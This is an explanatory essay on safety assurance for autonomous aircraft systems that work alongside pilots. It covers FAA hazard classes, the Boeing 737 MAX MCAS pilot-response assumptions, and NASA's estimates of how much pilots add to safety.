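# Assuring autonomous systems that work in teams with people

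## What assurance requires, and where the human enters the argument

Before an aircraft, a drone or a car may carry people or travel among them, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers call this assurance, which means building justified confidence, on evidence that others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They often set out the reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The setting matters because a drone that is safe enough over farmland may not be safe enough over a school. More and more of these machines share their task with a person, who may be a pilot, a remote operator or a passenger, so the argument for safety depends partly on what that person will do.

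Civil aviation is a good example of such an argument because its regulators publish the numbers. A new aircraft type in the United States needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For large airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way of showing that the aircraft's systems are safe. Applicants analyze failure conditions, which are the effects of a fault on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which part broke. They sort these conditions into five classes by severity, and more severe conditions must be rarer.

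| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
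| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A catastrophic condition has to meet a further test. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may bring it about, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit for systems of one accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The target therefore applies to each condition separately, and the FAA says it is not a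 goal for the accident rate. The agency keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service, but it also says that a calculation under the limit is not enough where experience shows that the failure can happen. That record comes from airliners with trained pilots at the controls. Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

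Failure rates suit parts that wear out. Software errors have no comparable rate, because they are in every copy from the first day, and nobody can test a complex system in every possible state. For such systems, the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. Neither failure rates nor development assurance fits the crew very well.

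The crew enters the argument early, at a step called the functional hazard assessment. For each of the aircraft's functions, analysts work out what would happen if it stopped working or malfunctioned, and assign a severity class to the result. The industry standard for this step also requires a description of the expected crew response, as Neogi, Graydon and colleagues note in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper written mostly at NASA.

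That description can greatly change how reliable the autonomous system must be. Suppose an autopilot can, very occasionally, roll the aircraft steeply without command. If the pilots notice, disconnect it and level the wings, the failure causes a fright and a brief increase in workload, which is a major condition. If they do nothing, the aircraft may be lost. Moving the failure from the catastrophic class to the major class relaxes the limit on the autopilot from one failure in a billion hours to one in 100,000. Only the pilots' expected behaviour justifies this 10,000-fold difference.

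The FAA permits this kind of credit under certain conditions. The applicant must verify that the warning appears, that crews will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the correct action in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, and it must not substitute for sound design. The applicant must also consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. The FAA does not require a probability of correct action, and it does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload tolerable, the analysis may treat the corrective action as done, which in effect sets the pilot's reliability to 1.

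That is a defensible shortcut for a familiar failure in a familiar cockpit, because long experience shows how crews respond. It is much harder to defend for a new arrangement. Manufacturers study crew reactions, for instance with pilots in simulators, but Neogi and colleagues report that the manufacturers follow their own internal processes. The industry has no well-established, agreed practice for validating an expected response or deciding how much justification is enough. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators requested guidance, and a standards committee has begun drafting it.

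### Teams and tools

The rules behind all this assume that the aircraft is a tool and that the pilot who uses it is responsible for its safe operation. In a human–machine team, by contrast, people and machines depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal, and the machine has some freedom to act. The difference is one of degree. An autopilot that holds the heading a pilot has dialled in is a tool, but a system that chooses a diversion airport and starts the descent while the pilot handles the radio is much closer to a teammate. Neogi and colleagues cite a definition from a 2021 US National Academies report that also requires a machine teammate to learn from what happens, which went beyond the systems of the time.

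Teaming makes assurance harder partly because people and systems change their behaviour in response to each other. Engineers like to check each component against its specification and then reason about the combination. But a pilot who has watched a system get it right a thousand times will probably check it less on the next flight, so changing the software can also change how the pilot behaves. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In their view, handing a task to a computer not only removes a human weakness but also creates new strengths and weaknesses in the person, often ones that nobody expected.

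A machine that adapts to its user or its surroundings can also influence the human. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, observe that present methods rely on authority passing predictably to a human when an automated function gets into trouble. They worry that with adaptive systems, the machine's estimate of the aircraft's state and the pilot's understanding of it may diverge. The pilot could then take over promptly but respond to a situation the aircraft is not in.

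Engineers cannot specify a person's behaviour the way they specify software. A requirement can state that a program must disconnect a faulty sensor within half a second, and a verification team can check the code against it. A procedure can require a pilot to do the same, but a tired pilot with two other alarms sounding may not manage it, even if the same pilot managed it earlier in the week. Training and good displays narrow the range of behaviour but do not guarantee a particular response.

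An authority–responsibility mismatch arises when one agent performs a task while another is responsible for the outcome, and so has to monitor it. Neogi and colleagues give the example of aircraft that cruise on wings and land vertically. Earlier studies had found these aircraft difficult to control during the transition between the two kinds of lift, which led to proposals for an automatic hover mode. In one version, the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed. The automation then performs the task, but the pilot is still responsible for the landing and may have to keep checking the displays to know what the aircraft is doing. The design replaces a flying task with a monitoring task, which the safety argument needs to address separately.

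### What automation does to the rescuer

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why watching automation is so awkward. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the jobs the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

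Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need to be more skilled than average. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them.

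Awareness is a separate problem from skill. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When an alarm calls an operator to the controls, they have no time to do this and must at first act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when it is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, checking its decisions as they happen is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for that person.

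Practice on the real controls or in a simulator helps, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most operator training. The argument rests on vigilance experiments and studies of process operators, so it indicates the direction of the effect in a cockpit more reliably than its size. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that common remedies, including training, procedures and design, can also enlarge the problems they are meant to solve.

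The dispute over whether people are inherently bad at monitoring is older, and usually starts from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan by ten psychologists. Engineers remember it for its list of what people and machines each do better. It also includes a warning that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and de Winter and Dodou credit it with identifying the ironies of automation decades before they were named.

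Neogi and colleagues take the 1951 report to mean that people are poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. The report only partly supports this reading. In their argument, Fitts and colleagues limit the claim to tasks with long stretches of inactivity, and they recommend giving people active roles. But their summary of the same chapter says without qualification that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors". The foreword predicts that readers will disagree, and the research programme lists the claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The narrower reading fits the argument better than it fits the summary. It also fits Bainbridge's evidence, which concerns people watching displays where nothing happens.

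If human cognition makes people poor monitors whatever the task, no safety argument should rely on a human monitor. If the problem is the design of the task, a safety argument might be able to rely partly on a pilot who is kept busy with the flight, but it would still need evidence that the design works. Fitts and colleagues preferred to have machines monitor people instead.

### One missed rescue in 10,000

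A simple calculation shows how much such an argument can ask of a person. Suppose the automation fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours, that every such failure destroys the aircraft unless the human steps in, and that the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours. Then

accident rate = failure rate × chance that the human misses the rescue

and 1 in a billion divided by 1 in 100,000 leaves 1 in 10,000. The human may miss one rescue in 10,000. It is the same factor that separated the major class from the catastrophic class in the autopilot example, where no one had to write it down.

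The FAA uses the same arithmetic for equipment. If one component fails once in 100,000 hours and a hidden fault in its backup would make that failure catastrophic, the chance that the backup is already broken must be no more than 1 in 10,000. Engineers can support that figure with failure rates and regular checks of the backup, but a figure for a human would have to come from trials.

If the true chance of a miss is *m*, the chance of *n* successful rescues in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 30,000. So it takes about 30,000 trials without a miss to say, with 95% confidence, that the human meets the target, because anyone who missed more often than the target allows would have had less than a 5% chance of that result. If there is one miss, it takes about 47,000 trials.

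At one failure per 100,000 hours, ordinary flying would take 3 billion hours to produce 30,000 failures, the same number of hours needed to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target directly by flying without an accident. Dividing the target between machine and human therefore reduces the flight hours only if researchers can stage the failures. They can do so in a simulator, but pilots who have met the same failure ten times that morning are no longer surprised by it, and surprise is a large part of what the trial should measure. A strict test would need about 30,000 pilots with one trial each. A more realistic study of 300 trials without a miss would support a miss rate of about 1 in 100. The automation would then have to fail no more than once in 10 million hours, a hundred times less often than the system in the example.

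The multiplication is valid only if the 1 in 10,000 is the chance of a miss *given that this failure has happened*, in whatever conditions come with it. A faulty sensor may feed bad data to both the autopilot and the display that the pilot would use to catch the error. If one failure in 1,000 leaves the pilot with no usable information, the miss rate cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the 1 in 10,000 allowed, however good the pilot is the rest of the time. For equipment, the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If Bainbridge is right, the two numbers in the product are also linked because automation that fails less often gives the human less practice at rescuing it.

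The calculation also leaves out time. Neogi and colleagues describe an aircraft with eight rotors whose flight computer suffers a catastrophic fault in controlling them, and say it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A pilot who catches every slow failure but no fast ones may have a respectable average over many trials, even though the aircraft remains unprotected against the fast ones.

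The last omission works in the human's favour. The sum covers failures that somebody thought of. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 report by an FAA working group on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and in over 45% of the malfunction cases there was no checklist or set procedure for the crew to follow. A hazard assessment gives no credit for rescuing an aircraft from a failure that is not on its list. The usual argument may therefore credit pilots with too much on the listed failures and with nothing at all on the others, and a designer who removes the pilot could lose protection that no document ever recorded. (People also cause trouble that the sum ignores, for example by switching off automation that was working properly.)

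The airline pilot is also the most favourable case, because this traditional safety role comes with training, a licence, direct control of the vehicle and responsibility for its safe operation. These do not prove a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but they give an assessor some reason to expect the pilot to respond correctly. Other people now have non-traditional roles, in which they take part in the operation without that training, control or responsibility. A remote assistant may advise a driverless car without being able to steer it, a mission specialist may be aboard to do a different job, and a passenger may have no job at all. When a safety argument needs one of them to act, the FAA's conditions for crediting a crew are much harder to meet, because there is little or no service experience of what such people do when the automation fails.

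## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that counted on a quick pilot response

Two crashes showed what can happen when a safety assessment assumes that pilots will take corrective action. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing's assessment had relied on the pilots to stop it.

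The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the engines' effect by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots use the same stabilizer to trim the aircraft, which means setting it so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

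*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. MCAS moved the stabilizer only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS did not compare their readings, and a high reading from either one was enough to activate it. A sensor stuck at a false high value could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

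### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing did consider unwanted activation in its functional hazard assessment. For normal flight it classed the failure as major, the class with a limit of about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. According to the NTSB, that classification rested on a chain of expectations about the pilots:

1. They would readily notice the failure, because the trim wheel in the cockpit would turn, the flight path would change or the column would become heavier.
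2. They would counter it at once by pulling on the column and retrimming, without needing a special procedure or unusual skill or strength.
3. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and carry out the procedure for it from memory. This includes holding the column firmly, setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and trimming by hand with the wheel.

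*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. It describes the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble.

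The figure came from FAA guidance for flight tests. A test pilot who triggers a failure on purpose knows what is coming and could correct it immediately, so under the guidance the pilot waits, often for three seconds after recognising the failure. Manufacturers seem to have taken this waiting time as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. The three-second wait dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance and several that contradicted it. Private pilots in FAA studies took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, airline pilots were also substantially slower than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

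Boeing also tested the failure with pilots in an engineering simulator, but its engineers produced the failure by moving the stabilizer directly. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. Because the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, the pilots did not experience the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, such as a stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings. The test therefore showed how pilots respond to a runaway stabilizer when nothing else seems to be wrong.

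Two further assumptions made the failure look less severe. Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would retrim after each. And when Boeing extended MCAS from high speeds to low speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its classification unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software versions that covered low speeds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) has a section on a Boeing test pilot's 10-second MCAS scenario, described as "catastrophic", so a slower response was conceivable.

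Besides the response time, Boeing took a probability from flight-test guidance. For one MCAS failure condition that it classed as hazardous, it combined the failure rate with a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This brought the result down to the required one in 10 million. The panel thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run and did not belong in a failure calculation.

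Classifying the unwanted activation as major also affected the design. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because of the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In effect, the assumption about the pilots' response allowed Boeing to design the system without a second sensor.

### Three crews and the same failure

The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had experienced the failure on the same aircraft while flying from Denpasar to Jakarta. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, about an hour and a half. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

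The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes what followed. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. The aircraft failed three times to climb as it should. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that it was diving, and the first officer said the column was "too heavy to hold back". The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on during a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

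This crew saved the aircraft, but not in the way Boeing had assumed. MCAS activated several times before they found the cause, and they had help from a third pilot who would not normally be there. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or report using the cutout switches, which had solved the problem.

The next crew faced the same stick shaker and disagreeing instruments, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS activated again five seconds later. They then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each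 activation, but their last few corrections were too small.

This crew repeatedly did much of what the second step of Boeing's reasoning predicted, but never got to the third. One likely reason is that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* runaway, whereas the movement on this flight came in bursts, and each time the pilots' corrections seemed to work for a few seconds.

The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had issued an emergency directive on the problem. The directive described repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. Shortly after liftoff the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, the instruments disagreed and a master caution alert appeared. After flap retraction, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after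 it stopped, which was 12 seconds after it had started, or three times the assumed response time. By then the stabilizer had moved about 2.4 degrees instead of 1.1. (He may have pulled on the column sooner.)

His first correction was only partial. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. This was the right procedure, but it also disconnected the electric trim that could have relieved the load, leaving only the hand wheel. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary investigation, the crew could not get manual trim to work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mis-trim increase, and that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces. The data suggest that the switches were no longer in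 cutout about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS started the final dive.

Classing the failure as major rather than catastrophic implied that crews would fail to save the aircraft no more than about once in 10,000 activations. At that rate, the chance of losing two aircraft in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because investigators examined them after the crashes. Still, at that rate crews would lose two aircraft in about 20,000 activations on average.

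### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect those responses. The board saw a similarity to the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew could not connect a series of failure messages to the right procedure. It also cited a 2002 study in which the FAA and industry had reported that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The board recommended that the FAA have manufacturers of all large airliners reconsider their assumptions about how pilots respond, taking every possible alert into account.

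Other investigators agreed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to justify a recognition and reaction time for each failure. A US government panel blamed decades-old assumptions about how pilots would behave, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Assumptions in Boeing 737 Max Approval Faulted by Experts* (2020). DW reported that the Indonesian investigators told victims' families that the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Manufacturers of other aircraft could therefore follow accepted practice and make the same mistake.

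Investigators disagreed about the crew's role in the second crash. The Ethiopian investigators' final report of December 2022, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gave a single probable cause: repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that this left out the pilots' performance. The NTSB argued, in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time.

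The NTSB's two positions are compatible. The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could recover from the failure. But a safety assessment has to establish how reliably ordinary crews will recover, and one successful recovery is little evidence of that.

### The other causes

A better estimate of response time would not have corrected the most direct fault, which was in the design of MCAS. The system did not compare the two sensors or adequately limit how far a false reading could drive it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed its own instructions for safe design, which called for engineers to try to remove a hazard, or reduce it through design or warnings, before relying on pilots. Comparing the sensors could have made the pilots' speed largely irrelevant to this failure.

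Boeing's analysis of combined failures should have caught the problem, but for angle-of-attack sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and the effects of a single false reading went unnoticed. The certification rules for modified aircraft also focused on changed parts and whatever the changes affected, and the sensors were the same as on the previous 737.

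A separate problem was that information on MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. The FAA board that assesses training therefore did not fully know about the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Pilots had no way of knowing that the function existed, which further weakened the assumption that they would recognise the failure.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. This included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for itself. The FAA office overseeing the work had 45 people, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff and believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation itself.

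The airline and its suppliers also contributed to the Lion Air crash. Malaysiakini reported that the Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's sensor, and saw strong indications that the airline's mechanics had not tested it when they installed it. The shop disputed the FAA's findings against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) also lists errors by the airline's pilots.

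### What now binds manufacturers

Boeing developed a software update that gave MCAS additional layers of protection, but this fixed only the 737 MAX. The NTSB was concerned that the FAA was still using the same process to certify other aircraft types.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 119 bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified large airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic assumptions about pilot response times. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical validation method, and must take account of scientific consensus. But the ban does not bind manufacturers until the FAA issues regulations following an expert review, and the FAA decides which regulations are necessary. A trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), listed the existing rules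 and guidance on response time in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), and none of them came from section 119.

Section 115 tells the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers of modified aircraft to assess each significant design change, using realistic response times, and to update the assessment when the design changes again. Section 128 gave the FAA a year to revise its policies so that manufacturers' operational evaluations use pilots from the airlines expected to fly the aircraft, and it requires manufacturers to include pilots with varying levels of experience. These changes should make the trials more representative, but the section does not set a standard for how quickly the pilots must respond.

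Most of the other changes are guidance. The FAA's 2024 document on system safety still allows analysts to assume that the crew will take the expected action. Europe's regulator published a memo in 2022 on human factors in functional hazard assessments. The FAA has also sponsored research, including Chandra, Sparko and Kendra's *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023).

GAMA found in 2023 that no guidance explained how to validate the assumptions about people in a hazard assessment, and it recommended that industry develop methods for doing so. In one of the two guides that followed, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), analysts identify the errors a crew could make, rate how severe each would be without safeguards, then identify safeguards and rate the severity again. For MCAS, these errors could have included setting the cutout switches before restoring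 trim. The method for identifying errors is qualitative, so it can show that an error matters but not how often crews will make it.

The second guide, GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (December 2025), helps manufacturers choose pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft, and sets out the roles of different kinds of pilots in the trials. This addresses one weakness of the four-second figure, which is that it came from guidance for test pilots. But a well-chosen airline pilot in a simulator may still expect something to fail. Both guides are voluntary.

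Two committees at SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, have been working together to bring human factors into safety assessment. GAMA reported in 2023 that their work could inform revisions of the two main industry documents on aircraft development and safety assessment. In 2025, Neogi and colleagues described guidance on crew responses as still being drafted. SAE calls the two documents recommended practices. They apply to a certification project when a manufacturer and a regulator agree to use them, as Boeing and the FAA did with one of them for the MAX.

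None of these measures provides a validated response time. A single figure for all failures would be hard to defend, since the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the time can depend on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot. GAMA therefore asked for a way to demonstrate a realistic time for each failure. One regulation on its 2023 list of existing rules does give a number. Manufacturers testing how an airliner handles when it is out of trim must assume three seconds of trim movement before the pilot reacts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA in 2019 to reconsider that figure, especially for automatic trim systems that rely on a pilot to notice a runaway.

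## NASA's attempt to measure how much safety pilots add

Investigators know in detail how one Lion Air crew saved a 737 MAX only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If mechanics had found the faulty sensor overnight, there would probably be little record of the rescue beyond an entry in a maintenance log. Most rescues, unlike accidents, don't lead to long public reports. Anyone who wants to replace pilots therefore has plenty of data on how pilots fail but very little on how often pilots help.

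People who argue that aircraft would be safer without pilots usually cite the statistic that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. In a 2016 paper on air taxis, Uber called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and said that operators seeking the safest possible service would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible". In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that this reasoning presupposes that people make flying less safe.

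The 80% is the chance of finding a human error once an accident has happened. The case for removing pilots depends instead on how many accidents would happen without them. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year, and that pilots cause 80 of them but prevent another 500. Human error would then account for 80% of the accidents in the database. But if pilots were removed and nothing else prevented those 500 accidents, there would be 520 a year, made up of those 500 and the 20 that pilots didn't cause.

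Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that had returned from missions and at first wanted to put armour where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident statistics have the opposite gap to Wald's sample, since they leave out the flights that landed safely.

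### The 157,000-to-1 estimate

Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, used published figures to show how large the gap might be. Holbrook (2021), in the *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*, combined three of them:

- Boeing's statistics on commercial jets worldwide list 244 million departures and 388 accidents from 2007 to 2016. An accident here means that the aircraft was a total loss, that somebody died, or both.
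- Pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. This figure comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of FAA staff, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers.
- Human error contributes to 80% of accidents, the upper end of the usual range.

Barshi (2023), in *Learning from what goes well*, a NASA presentation, fills in the resulting table step by step.

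| | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention had a part | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| Human intervention had no part | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

Subtracting the 388 accidents from the departures leaves 243,999,612 safe flights. 20% of those flights is about 48.8 million, and 80% of the accidents is about 310. Holbrook divided 48.8 million by 310 and concluded that pilots intervene to keep flights safe over 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes.

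Some retellings give a different number of flights. *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion piece by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University president Butler, gives 266 million but repeats the result of nearly 49 million interventions. A fifth of 266 million would be about 53 million, so NASA's figure of 244 million flights must be the correct one.

The six- and eight-digit numbers look more precise than they are. If human error caused 70% of the accidents instead of 80%, the ratio would rise to about 180,000 to 1.

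### Interventions are not averted accidents

The working group reported that malfunctions were a *threat* on 20% of normal flights, and it defined a threat as something that can make an operation more complex and potentially reduce safety margins. It did not count rescues or interventions, so the estimate does not mean that pilots prevented 49 million accidents. The group does say that crews have to deal with malfunctions, so "intervene" is a reasonable word for what they do, but the action may be as small as working through a short checklist.

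Most of these malfunctions must be fairly minor. Under the FAA's limits, an aircraft with 100 major failure conditions, each as frequent as the rules allow, would have one of them about once in 1,000 flight hours, which is far less often than every fifth flight. However, a failure with a mild classification could be more serious without a pilot, because the classification already takes the crew's response into account.

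The ratio makes more sense as a break-even point. Suppose that removing pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents involving human error, which is generous to the machines. Suppose also that a fraction *q* of the 48.8 million flights with malfunctions would have ended in an accident without a pilot. Removing pilots would then have made flying more dangerous if

48.8 million × *q* > 310

or, in other words, if *q* was greater than about 1 in 157,000. If *q* was 1 in 1,000, flying without pilots would have added 48,800 accidents over the decade. If it was 1 in a million, it would have added 49 and prevented 310.

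So Holbrook's argument can hold even if most interventions are trivial, provided that at least one malfunction in 157,000 would be dangerous without a pilot. That seems a modest requirement, but nobody knows the actual fraction, *q*, and it depends on what replaces the pilot. It would be high for a present-day airliner with an empty cockpit, could be much lower for an aircraft whose computers were built to handle malfunctions, and would be different again for an airliner that kept one of its two pilots. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023), an FAA-sponsored report by Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, covers what human contributions to safety imply for crew size and levels of automation.

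A rough check on the same data shows why accident records cannot supply *q*. The working group found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents it reviewed. If that share held for all 388 accidents, about 58 of them involved malfunctions, or one for every 840,000 flights with a malfunction. The accident rate for all flights was one in 629,000. With pilots aboard, a malfunction therefore seems to make little difference to the risk. Either pilots handle malfunctions very well or most malfunctions matter very little, and the figures fit both explanations. (They are also shaky, since the group reviewed only 26 accidents, according to Chandra and colleagues.)

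The two sides of the ratio also count different kinds of things. One includes every malfunction that a crew handled, however small, but the other includes only human error that contributed to an accident, leaving out errors that did not lead to one. The working group's observations include many unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land at the wrong speed, for example, or off its proper path. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around, but crews did so only 3% of the time. They landed within all the normal limits 87% of the time, and in the other 10% they landed safely but outside some limit, such as by touching down slightly long. If handling a malfunction counts in the pilots' favour even when it would have caused no harm, their harmless lapses should arguably count against them.

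Sorting flights by outcome also misses partial rescues. In 2009 a US Airways crew lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds and ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived, but the aircraft was a total loss, so the flight was an accident by Holbrook's definition.

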